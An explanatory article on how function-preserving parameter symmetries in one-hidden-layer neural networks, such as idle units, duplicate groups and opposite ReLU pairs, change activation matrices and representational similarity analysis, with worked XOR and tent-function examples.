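# Redundant features from parameter symmetries in overparameterised neural networks, and how they change the geometry of activations

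## What do hidden units, features and representational geometry mean?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of intermediate layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, one for each unit in the layer. To learn how a network does its task, researchers often record the activations for many inputs and compare which inputs produce similar ones. But many different settings of a network's weights can produce exactly the same output. Some of these settings include units that cancel each other's effects, duplicate each other, or have no effect on later layers. The activations of these units are the network's redundant features. They don't affect the output for any input, but they change the similarities that researchers measure.

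### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network in which this happens has a single hidden layer, a row of units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input numbers by its incoming weights, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of the units' activities:

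f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, and σ is the activation function. The readout weight aⱼ sets how strongly, and with what sign, unit j contributes to the output. In a network with several outputs, each unit has one readout weight per output. Some networks also add a constant called an output bias to the final sum, which does not affect the hidden layer.

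Recording every hidden unit's activation on P inputs gives the activation matrix H, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. A column is the whole layer's response to one input. A feature here is a row of H, which lists one unit's values across all the inputs. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" to mean a direction in the activations that stands for some concept, but a feature here need not stand for anything.

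### From activations to geometry

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region's response to a stimulus as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The representational geometry is the arrangement of the points for many stimuli, and the same description applies to a layer of artificial units. One way to represent this arrangement is the representational similarity matrix (RSM). Its entry for a pair of inputs is the inner product of the two responses, calculated by multiplying each unit's activities on the two inputs and summing over the units. If H is the matrix of activities with one row per unit and one column per input, the RSM is HᵀH. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so it is the same for layers of any width.

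The same sum looks different when one groups it by unit. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write it as

HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … , with one term for each hidden unit,

where vⱼ is the feature of unit j, set upright as a column. Each term is a table of one unit's activities multiplied by one another, a "rank-one" matrix because all its rows are multiples of a single row. A unit with activity 3 at one input and 2 at another adds 6 to the entry for that pair. The readout weights appear nowhere in this sum. Any unit that is active at all adds its term to the RSM, and the size of the term depends on how strongly the unit responds and in no way on whether the output uses it.

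Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but it is hard to establish which unit of a model should match which neuron or voxel (a small volume of tissue in a brain scan). Their method, representational similarity analysis or RSA, compares these dissimilarity matrices instead of the raw activity. This avoids the problem because the rows and columns stand for stimuli, and the model and the brain can receive the same stimuli. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. An analyst estimates the activity pattern for each stimulus, computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, compares the matrix with one from a model or another brain, and then estimates the uncertainty of the comparison.

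Theiss and colleagues use a version based on inner products. They take the entries above the diagonal of two RSMs, which gives P(P − 1)/2 numbers from each for P inputs, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists. They leave out the diagonal because it pairs each input with itself. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists agree up to a shift and a positive rescaling. The full RSM also determines distances, because the squared distance between two responses is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry they share.

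### Why researchers read computation from geometry

Geometry arguably matters because other parts of a brain or network have to work with it. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that two classes of stimuli may be distinguishable under many different arrangements, but that the arrangement still affects what a region can do. Later regions can easily treat stimuli that lie close together as one group, which gives a basis for generalisation.

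Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that the responses of individual neurons determine the geometry, but quite different sets of neurons can have the same geometry. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole cloud of points leaves the distances between points unchanged. This is an advantage for RSA because it allows comparisons across individuals and species. Redundant features, however, cause trouble because they allow networks that compute the same function to have many different geometries.

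*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compares neural networks with people switching between tasks. ReLU networks with one hidden layer were trained to classify an image by its horizontal position in one context and by its vertical position in another. Networks that started from large random weights kept a grid-like geometry that preserved both positions in both contexts. Networks that started from small weights compressed the irrelevant position in each context and represented the two contexts along perpendicular directions. Human volunteers judged pictures of trees by the density of their branches or of their leaves. Using RSA on brain scans, Flesch and colleagues found that the perpendicular arrangement correlated strongly with activity in three areas of frontal and parietal cortex,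 while activity in early visual cortex mostly followed branch density. They concluded that the frontal and parietal codes are consistent with those of the networks that started from small weights. Inferring the kind of solution from a match in geometry assumes that each kind of solution has its own geometry.

Researchers now interpret the geometry of large language models in a similar way, and support their interpretations with interventions. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models play a game in which the correct answer to each nonsense word is "left" or "right", and the rule reverses without warning. In the sessions where a model adjusted its answers to the other words after a single error, its activations separated the hidden rule from the identity of the word, much as neuroscientists have reported for the human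 hippocampus. Training that pushed the higher layers towards this geometry made sessions with such adjustments 2.7 times as common. Zeng and Wang call the geometry a mechanistic principle of inference.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which month comes four months after June. The language model Llama-3.1-8B encodes the numbers involved partly as positions on circles. Training the model only to tidy those circles, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as ordinary training did. But copying only the tidied circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, so the training had useful effects outside the part of the geometry that it targeted. An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't settle which parts of the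 activity improve the answers.

van den Bosch and colleagues touch on the same gap when they remark that to represent something would imply that the activity is used in some computation, or at the very least that it carries information about the stimulus. A hidden unit with a readout weight of zero can meet the weaker condition while failing the stronger one.

### A two-unit network for XOR

A network small enough to work through by hand illustrates the problem. The XOR ("exclusive or") task is to determine whether two inputs, each −1 or 1, have different signs. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on this task, starting from random weights. Of these, 296 reached a loss of practically zero, and they fell into six types. The network below is an idealised version of one type, which included 32 of the 296.

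Both hidden units depend on the input only through the quantity u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. One unit computes ReLU(u) and has readout weight 2. Its partner computes ReLU(u + √2) and has readout weight −1. An output bias of 1/√2 completes the network:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2

A positive output means that the signs differ.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | u | ReLU(u) | ReLU(u + √2) | Output | Signs differ? |
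|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | √2 | −1/√2 | no |
| (1, −1) | −√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 | yes |
| (−1, 1) | √2 | √2 | 2√2 | 1/√2 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | √2 | −1/√2 | no |

The two ReLU columns, read from top to bottom, are the features (0, 0, √2, 0) and (√2, 0, 2√2, √2). Laid on their sides they form the two rows of H. The inner products between responses then give the RSM:

| | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
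|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(−1, −1)** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **(1, −1)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **(−1, 1)** | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **(1, 1)** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The six entries above the diagonal, row by row, are 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 4. These are the numbers that RSA would correlate with another matrix.

Even this tiny RSM is a poor guide to what the network does. Its largest off-diagonal entries, the two 4s, are for pairs of inputs that get opposite answers. Distances are no better a guide, because (1, −1) and (−1, 1) get the same answer but are farther apart than any other pair, at a squared distance of 10. The two units also contribute unequally to the RSM. ReLU(u) is active at only one input, so it contributes to a single diagonal entry, and all six off-diagonal entries come from ReLU(u + √2). Deleting ReLU(u) would therefore not change the RSA result, although the output at (−1, 1) would fall to −3/√2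 and the network would get that input wrong.

### How many units does the function need?

Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output at every possible input. We need this definition to ask whether a network has more units than it needs. Matching outputs on the four XOR inputs are not enough. A network with units ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), readout weights of 1 and an output bias of −1/√2 gives the same four outputs as the network above, so it solves the same task. But at the input (2, −2) it outputs 3/√2, while the network above outputs 1/√2, so the two compute different functions.

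By that standard, the XOR network needs both of its units. As u increases, its output stays at 1/√2 until u = −√2, falls with slope −1 until u = 0, and then rises with slope 1. The function therefore bends along two parallel lines in the input plane. A ReLU unit bends its output along only one line, and a sum of units can bend only where at least one of them does, so two units are the minimum for this function. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, proved more generally that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network needs at least one unit for each line along which its function bends. Some functions need one or two more units than they have lines.

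Theiss and colleagues call a network irreducible if no function-preserving change of its parameters leads to a narrower one, and overparameterised if some such change does. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use "functional symmetry" for a parameter change that leaves the output the same at every input. Machine-learning papers also use "overparameterised" for a network with more parameters than data points to fit, a sense Dereich and Kassing mention in their introduction. The XOR network has nine parameters (four incoming weights, two hidden biases, two readout weights and the output bias) and four data points, so it is overparameterised by this definition, even though it is irreducible. A three-unit network of the same kind trained on a million examples has far fewer parameters (13) than data points, but it can still contain an idle unit. Redundant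 features depend on the number of units the function needs, so "overparameterised" here always refers to width.

Suppose the XOR network gains a third hidden unit whose incoming weights make it active at two or more of the four inputs, and whose readout weight is zero. The unit contributes nothing to the output anywhere in the plane. But H now has a third row, and the RSM gains the term v₃v₃ᵀ, which raises at least one of the six entries that RSA compares. H alone does not show that the new unit has no effect on the output. Since the two-unit and three-unit networks agree at every possible input, the difference in their geometries cannot reflect anything about the function they compute.

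## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

Adding an idle unit is only one of many changes that leave a network's function alone, and most of them follow a few simple rules. The XOR network is small enough to try several of them on:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2, where u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

The output is a sum over hidden units, so two units can trade places without changing it, as long as each keeps its own incoming weights, bias and readout weight. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is 2 for the XOR network and more than 3.6 million for a layer of ten. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, count (n!)^(d − 1) equivalent parameter settings for a network with d − 1 hidden layers of n units each, since each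 layer can be reordered independently.

In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its readout weight by α also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). For example, the term 2 ReLU(u) in the XOR network could be written as ReLU(2u) or 200 ReLU(u/100). The factor has to be positive because ReLU(−u) is active on the other side of the line u = 0. This positive-scaling symmetry holds for every activation function with the same property, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope. Since α can be any positive number, rescaling gives a continuous range of equivalent weights, unlike reordering, which gives a finite number.

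If a unit's activation function is odd or even, some of its weights can change sign without changing the network's function. The function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and readout weight leaves the function unchanged. For example, 3 tanh(2x + 1) and −3 tanh(−2x − 1) are the same function. With an even activation function such as the Gaussian exp(−z²), where σ(−z) = σ(z), the incoming weights and bias change sign but the readout weight does not.

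Zhao and colleagues credit the permutation symmetry to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen, and the sign flips of tanh networks to a 1993 paper by Hecht-Nielsen and two colleagues. Together these symmetries give a tanh network with n hidden units n! · 2ⁿ equivalent settings of its weights, or 48 for three units. Sussmann (1992) proved in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map* that there are no others if the network has one hidden layer, one output and no unit that one could remove or merge with another. *Functionally equivalent feedforward neural networks* (Kůrková and Kainen, 1994) examines the same question for a much wider range of activation functions.

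A network with units to spare falls outside Sussmann's theorem, and it has many more ways to keep its function.

### What spare units allow

Suppose that K hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same bias. They all have the same activity, so together they contribute that activity multiplied by the sum of their readout weights:

a₁σ(w · x + b) + … + a_Kσ(w · x + b) = (a₁ + … + a_K) σ(w · x + b)

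If the readout weights of identical units sum to zero, the units form a zero group, which contributes nothing to the output whatever incoming weights they share. The idle unit from the XOR example is the simplest case, a group of one with a readout weight of 0. Two units that both compute ReLU(x₁), with readout weights 5 and −5, form a larger group, and so do three copies with readout weights 1, 2 and −3. The units in these larger groups are not individually idle, so deleting only the copy with readout weight −5 would add 5 ReLU(x₁) to the output.

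Theiss and colleagues also require that no smaller subset of the units in a zero group has readout weights that sum to zero. Four copies with readout weights 1, −1, 2 and −2 therefore count as two zero groups of two units each. This condition prevents the same redundancy from appearing in the catalogue under several descriptions, and it doesn't affect which networks are equivalent.

If the readout weights sum to some other number, the units form a duplicate group, which is equivalent to a single unit with that number as its readout weight. In the XOR network, one could replace 2 ReLU(u) with two copies of ReLU(u), each with readout weight 1. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, illustrate an uneven division with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which here would mean readout weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Shares may also be negative, so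 readout weights of 7 and −5 would work too. In a network with several outputs, the division can differ between outputs, since each output has its own weighted sum.

For ReLU units, Sareen and colleagues also describe a split that halves a unit's incoming weights and bias, makes two copies and gives each the full original readout weight. The XOR term 2 ReLU(u) becomes 2 ReLU(u/2) + 2 ReLU(u/2), which has the same value. Duplicating the unit and then rescaling the copies gives the same result, so this split adds no equivalent networks beyond those the earlier rules allow.

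A spare unit can also have incoming weights of zero. Its activity is then σ(b) at every input, so it adds the constant aσ(b) to the output. Unless this constant is zero, such a constant unit preserves the function only if something else cancels it. For example, adding a ReLU unit with zero incoming weights, bias 3 and readout weight 2 to the XOR network would raise every output by 6. Lowering the output bias by 6 would cancel this, as would adding a second constant unit that contributes −6. A ReLU unit with zero incoming weights and a negative bias needs no compensation because its activity is always 0.

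Zero groups, duplicate groups and constant units exist for every activation function. The remaining symmetries depend on how the activation function's values at z and −z are related.

### Pairs of units with opposite weights

Any activation function is the sum of an even part e(z) = (σ(z) + σ(−z))/2 and an odd part o(z) = (σ(z) − σ(−z))/2. For ReLU the even part is |z|/2 and the odd part is z/2. If one unit receives z and another receives −z, because their incoming weights and biases are exact opposites, their joint contribution is

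a₁σ(z) + a₂σ(−z) = (a₁ + a₂) e(z) + (a₁ − a₂) o(z)

Opposite readout weights remove the even part, and equal readout weights remove the odd part. This matters when the remaining part is simple. With ReLU and readout weights 1 and −1, the pair contributes the linear function ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. With the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the even part is the constant ½, so two sigmoid units with inputs z and −z and readout weights of 1 sum to 1.

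In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) recognised the linear case as a symmetry that affects many common activation functions, including ReLU and three smooth functions that resemble it: GELU, SiLU and softplus. Theiss and colleagues then checked all 21 single-input activation functions in the neural-network module of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. Apart from the identity, nine have a linear odd part, six have a constant even part and five have neither. The table shows some of these functions and the Gaussian.

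| Activation function | Simple part | What an opposite pair can be reduced to |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, SiLU, softplus | odd part is a line mz | a linear term, with opposite readout weights |
| Gaussian | odd part is zero | nothing, with opposite readout weights |
| sigmoid, hard sigmoid | even part is a constant | a constant, with equal readout weights |
| tanh, hard tanh, soft sign | even part is zero | nothing, with equal readout weights |
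| ELU, SELU, Mish, ReLU6 | neither | no simpler term |

For tanh and the Gaussian, the pair preserves the function by itself. For the others, it leaves a line or a constant that the rest of the network has to cancel. Three ReLU pairs can do this for one another:

[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)] − [ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)] − [ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)] = (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − x₂ = 0

At the input (3, −1), for instance, the brackets equal 2, 3 and −1, and 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. A network could therefore contain all six units without any effect on its output. A search for idle units or identical copies would miss them, because all six have non-zero readout weights and no two have the same incoming weights. Four sigmoid units can cancel similarly: σ(3x) + σ(−3x) − σ(x) − σ(−x) = 1 − 1 = 0.

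Opposite units can also replace part of a unit that contributes to the function. The XOR term 2 ReLU(u) equals ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) + u, so one could move half of its readout weight to an opposite unit if the network supplied the missing u. The pair ReLU(u + 3) − ReLU(−u − 3) equals u + 3, and lowering the output bias by 3 cancels the constant. The network then computes the same function with five hidden units instead of two. A group of opposite units like this acts like a group of duplicates, except for a linear term, or a constant term if the units are sigmoid.

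### Two networks for the tent function

With ReLU, even networks that have no units to spare can differ by more than order and scale. Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with the tent function, max(0, 1 − |x|), which is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1. One network computes it as

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

and another reverses every incoming weight and bias while keeping the readout weights:

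ReLU(−x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x)

| x | Activities in the first network | Activities in the second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The outputs also agree between these points. Reversing a unit changes its activity from ReLU(z) to ReLU(−z), a difference of z. The outputs of the two networks therefore differ by (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1), which is 0 for every x. The reversal has to include all three units, because no smaller selection of these terms sums to zero.

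Reordering and positive scaling cannot turn one network into the other, because both preserve the sign of the incoming weights, which are all positive in the first network and all negative in the second. Neither network has a spare unit, since the tent has three bends and each network has three units. Two ReLU networks of the smallest possible width can therefore compute the same function with quite different hidden activity, so Sussmann's theorem for tanh networks has no direct counterpart for ReLU.

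The symmetries connect the two networks through a wider one. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be x + 1, x and x − 1, with readout weights 1, −2 and 1. For each original unit, we add a copy with its readout weight negated and an opposite unit with the original readout weight. Each added pair contributes a line, and the three lines sum to zero, so the network now has nine units and still computes the tent. Each original unit forms a zero group with its negated copy, so these six units can be removed. The remaining three form the second network. Adding any one pair alone would change the function, because the lines cancel only when all three are summed.

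### Symmetry orbits and irreducible networks

Theiss and colleagues call two networks symmetry-equivalent if a finite sequence of these changes turns one into the other. A joint change, such as adding three pairs to the tent network, counts as one step if its leftover terms cancel. A symmetry orbit is the set of all networks, of any width, that are symmetry-equivalent to one another. Its narrowest members are the irreducible networks. Both tent networks are irreducible members of the same orbit, as are all their reordered and rescaled versions.

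Two networks in the same orbit always compute the same function, but an orbit may not contain every network that computes it. Sareen and colleagues point out that a given list of symmetries reaches all of them only if the list includes every function-preserving change. It therefore takes a proof to show that any two networks computing the same function are in the same orbit.

Mathematicians usually describe symmetries as a group, in which any operation can follow any other. Symmetries that change a network's width don't meet this condition. An operation that adds a fourth unit to a three-unit network cannot be applied to a network of ten, and one cannot keep merging units below the smallest width. Sareen and colleagues therefore use a groupoid, in which only some operations can follow one another.

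### One spare unit joins the separate minima

Spare units also change how the equivalent networks lie relative to one another. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the error of the network's outputs. Suppose a network needs at least r hidden units to reach zero loss, and that with r units the zero-loss weights are unique except for the order of the units. A network of width r then has r! separate zero-loss settings, one for each order, and any continuous path between two of them passes through settings with a higher loss.

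Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that a single extra unit connects all the solutions that differ only in the order of their units. Their proof alternates two moves that leave the function unchanged. The first changes the incoming weights of a unit whose readout weight is zero, and the second shifts readout weight between two units with the same incoming weights. Together, these moves can exchange any two units.

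Units A and B compute the function 2σ(x) + 5σ(3x), where σ is a smooth activation function without odd or even symmetry. Unit C is spare. Each cell gives the incoming weight first and the readout weight second.

| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Slide the incoming weight of C to 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Pass the readout weight of A to C | 1, 0 | 3, 5 | 1, 2 |
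| Slide the incoming weight of A to 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Pass the readout weight of B to A | 3, 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Slide the incoming weight of B to 1 | 3, 5 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Pass the readout weight of C to B | 3, 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |

A and B have swapped places, and C can return to 7. The function stayed the same throughout, even partway through each slide, but the activities of the hidden units changed.

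For two necessary units and one spare, Şimşek and colleagues count 12 flat pieces that together form the connected set. In six of them, one unit has a readout weight of zero, and in the other six, two units have the same incoming weights. For three necessary units and one spare, there are 60 pieces. In a network with several hidden layers, one extra unit per layer is enough to connect all the reorderings, again assuming that the smallest zero-loss network is unique apart from order. Şimşek and colleagues leave out ReLU because they would also have to include positive scaling, but both moves in the table work for ReLU units too.

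Brea and colleagues had found a related result two years earlier in networks without a spare unit. They forced two units in a layer towards each other until their incoming weights matched, letting all the other weights adjust. This usually raises the loss, because the network loses the use of one unit. But once the two have merged, one of them can serve as the spare, and the layer's units can be put in any order without raising the loss further. Şimşek and colleagues showed that with one more unit, the same exchanges can be made without raising the loss.

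### A test for ReLU networks

Theiss and colleagues found a test for whether two networks belong to the same orbit. It avoids searching for a sequence of changes between them, which could be difficult because the sequence might pass through much wider networks. The test applies to any nonlinear activation function with the positive-scaling property. These functions all have the form σ(z) = δ|z| + mz with δ ≠ 0, and for ReLU both δ and m are ½.

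The test first sorts the units by where they bend. Two units belong to the same class if the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple, positive or negative, of those of the other. Both then bend along the same line in the input plane, or along the same hyperplane if there are more than two inputs. Constant units don't belong to any class. For each class q one computes a summed rescaled readout,

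β_q = Σ ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖ aⱼ, taken over the units j in the class,

where ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖ is the length of the list of incoming weights and bias, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying by the length makes the result independent of how a unit divides its scale between the incoming and outgoing sides.

Everything else goes into a leftover, r(x). It collects the linear parts maⱼ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) of all the units in the classes, plus the contributions of any constant units. An output bias belongs here too, since it has the same effect as a constant unit. The function is then

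f(x) = Σ β_q φ_q(x) + r(x), with φ_q(x) = δ|w · x + b| / ‖(w, b)‖,

where (w, b) belongs to any unit in class q. Two networks are symmetry-equivalent exactly when they have the same β_q for every class and the same leftover. If one of the networks has no units in some class, its β_q for that class counts as zero.

The two tent networks pass the test. In both, the summed rescaled readouts are √2, −2 and √2 for the classes that bend at −1, 0 and 1. The leftover is ½[(x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1)] = 0 in the first network and the negative of this, also 0, in the second. The two XOR networks from earlier compute different functions, and they fail the test. Both have β = 2 for the class that bends at u = 0, which in the network with units ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) is the sum 1 + 1. That network has no units in the class that bends at u = −√2, whereas the network with units ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + √2) has β =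 −√3 there.

One half of the proof shows that none of the symmetries changes β_q or r. A zero group adds nothing to β_q, a duplicate group keeps the total, and a linear pair has opposite readout weights that cancel. The other half generalises the route between the tent networks. To get from network A to network B, one adds a copy of A with negated readout weights and a copy of B. If the two networks agree on β_q and r, the added units contribute zero in total and divide into zero groups, linear pairs and any constant units. The original units of A then cancel against their negated copies, which leaves B. Theiss and colleagues also prove versions of the test for the other activation functions, with smaller classes. For tanh, a class contains only units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite, and the opposite units count with a minus sign.

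Theiss and colleagues call a class essential if its β_q is not zero. Every network in the orbit must contain at least one unit from each essential class, because units in other classes cannot produce that class's bend. Units in non-essential classes can often be removed, but not always. For example, the function f(x) = x has no bends and so no essential classes, but a ReLU network needs two units to compute it, such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The pair ReLU(x + 4) − ReLU(−x − 4) with an output bias of −4 computes the same function. The bends of the two units must cancel, but they can do so at any value of x.

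### Is the list complete?

The activation function determines whether these symmetries account for every network with the same function. Şimşek and colleagues studied a teacher–student setting, where a student network trains to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. They proved that, under their assumptions, every wider student with zero loss consists only of zero groups and copies of the teacher's units, where the readout weights of each unit's copies sum to that unit's own readout weight.

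The assumptions are fairly strict. Both networks have one hidden layer and no biases, the teacher has the smallest possible width and is unique up to reordering its hidden neurons, and the student must match it on inputs that cover the whole input space. The activation function must be infinitely differentiable. Its value at 0 must be non-zero, as must infinitely many of its even-order derivatives and infinitely many of its odd-order derivatives at 0.

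The condition on derivatives comes from the proof. Subtracting the teacher from the student and merging units with the same incoming weights leaves a sum of units that is constant everywhere. Along a suitable line through the origin, the incoming weights reduce to distinct numbers β₁, β₂, …, with readout weights A₁, A₂, …. Because the sum is constant, its n-th derivative at 0, σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) · (A₁β₁ⁿ + A₂β₂ⁿ + …), must be zero. For large n, the term with the largest |β| outgrows all the others combined, so its readout weight must be zero, and the argument repeats for the next largest. If β and −β are tied for the largest, even values of n show that their readout weights sum to zero and odd values show that they are equal, so both must be zero.

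Softplus, the sigmoid and tanh each lack one of the two kinds of derivative, and these gaps correspond exactly to their opposite pairs, which leave a line, a constant and nothing respectively. Şimşek and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for all three functions once the list includes those pairs. Martinelli and colleagues extended the list to networks with biases and to more activation functions, and describe it as complete. Theiss and colleagues disagree, because Martinelli and colleagues did not prove that the longer list covers every zero-loss student. A bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the inputs to a network with biases never cover the whole input space, which the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues requires them to do.

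Theiss and colleagues also don't claim that their list is exhaustive, but their test implies that it is for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. At a typical point on a line where one class of units bends, no other class bends, so the change in the function's slope across the line depends only on that class's β_q. The function therefore determines every β_q, and subtracting the bends from the function gives the leftover. Two networks that compute the same function must then agree on everything the test compares, so they are symmetry-equivalent. It follows that the smallest network in the orbit is also the smallest one-hidden-layer ReLU network that computes the function.

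This is not true of every activation function in common use. Hard tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range, satisfies

2 hardtanh(x/2) = hardtanh(x + 1) + hardtanh(x − 1)

Both sides equal x between −2 and 2, −2 below that range, and 2 above it. The left side is a network with one unit, and the right side has two. No two of these three units have incoming weights and biases that are both equal or both opposite, so none of the symmetries relates the two networks, and they lie in different orbits. The two-unit network is irreducible by the definition of Theiss and colleagues, although a single unit could replace it. With such functions, counting only the networks related by the listed symmetries underestimates how many different networks compute the same thing.

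All of these results concern weight changes that preserve the function at every input. Far more changes preserve the outputs on a finite training set. For example, Martinelli and colleagues describe units whose bend lies outside the range of the data. If all training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit ReLU(x − 10) is never active on them, so its readout weight can take any value without changing the training loss, though it affects the network's output at x = 11. A finite training set can also split the set of minima into disconnected pieces. Şimşek and colleagues cite a 2019 dataset by Kuditipudi and colleagues on which even ReLU networks with spare units have isolated zero-loss weight settings.

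## What do these changes do to a layer's activations?

A layer's activations depend on its incoming weights and biases but not on its readout weights, so many symmetries have the same effect on the activation matrix H. For example, two identical units with readout weights 5 and −5 form one zero group, while two identical idle units form two zero groups, but both pairs add the same two rows to H. Theiss and colleagues proved that every symmetry in their catalogue acts on H through three operations and their reverses: adding rows, duplicating existing rows, and scaling rows by nonzero numbers.

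### Addition, duplication and scaling

The table lists the operations for each symmetry. Removing or merging units reverses them.

| Change to the network | Effect on the rows of H |
|---|---|
| Reordering units | rows change places |
| Positive scaling (ReLU, leaky ReLU) | scales a row by a positive number |
| Sign flip, odd activation function | scales a row by −1 |
| Sign flip, even activation function | none |
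| Adding a zero group of K units | adds one row and duplicates it to make K copies |
| Replacing a unit with a duplicate group of K units | duplicates the unit's row to make K copies |
| Adding a constant unit | adds a row with the same value at every input |
| Adding opposite units that contribute only a line, a constant or nothing | adds the rows σ(z) and σ(−z), and duplicates them if the group has more than two units |
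| Replacing a unit with a mixture of copies and opposite units | adds the row σ(−z), and duplicates either row as needed |

When several changes have to happen together, their operations are applied in sequence. On the route between the two tent networks, adding the three pairs duplicates the first network's rows and adds the second network's rows. Removing the zero groups then deletes both copies of the first network's rows.

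Every symmetry acts through these operations, but many ways of adding or scaling rows don't correspond to any symmetry. For example, doubling a row of a tanh network can give activities above 1, which no tanh unit can produce. An added row must also be one that some unit can compute. No ReLU unit has activities of 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1, because a ReLU unit can't be active on both sides of a point where its output is 0.

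### A formula for the activation matrix

These operations lead to a formula for the activation matrix of any ReLU network in a given symmetry orbit:

H = diag(α) · D · [F; U]

Here [F; U] is the matrix F with the matrix U placed below it. The parts have the following meanings:

- F contains the distinct features from the essential classes. Rescaling a class's incoming weights and bias to have length 1 gives two possible features, ReLU(w · x + b) and ReLU(−w · x − b), which are active on opposite sides of the line where the class bends. F contains whichever of the two the network uses, so it has one or two rows for each essential class.
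- U contains the K distinct features that come from non-essential classes and constant units. It can be empty.
- D is a matrix of zeros and ones that duplicates rows. It makes νᵢ copies of row i, where each νᵢ is a whole number of at least 1. The νᵢ add up to the number of hidden units.
- diag(α) is a matrix with positive numbers α₁, α₂, … on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. It scales the row of unit j by αⱼ.

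The formula holds because every network in the orbit has at least one unit in each essential class. The features of any other units go into U.

For example, take the XOR network with units ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + √2), where u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and add four idle copies of ReLU(v + √2), where v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. F has two rows, ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + √2)/√3, where √3 is the length of the second unit's incoming weights and bias together. U has the single row ReLU(v + √2). The numbers of copies are 1, 1 and 4, and the scales are 1 and √3 for the two original units and 1 for each added unit.

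Not every matrix of this form occurs in the orbit. For example, the tent function has three essential classes, each with two possible features. A three-unit network built from ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), with the readout weights that give the correct bends, computes the tent plus the line 1 − x. Among three-unit networks, only the two whose units all face the same way compute the tent itself.

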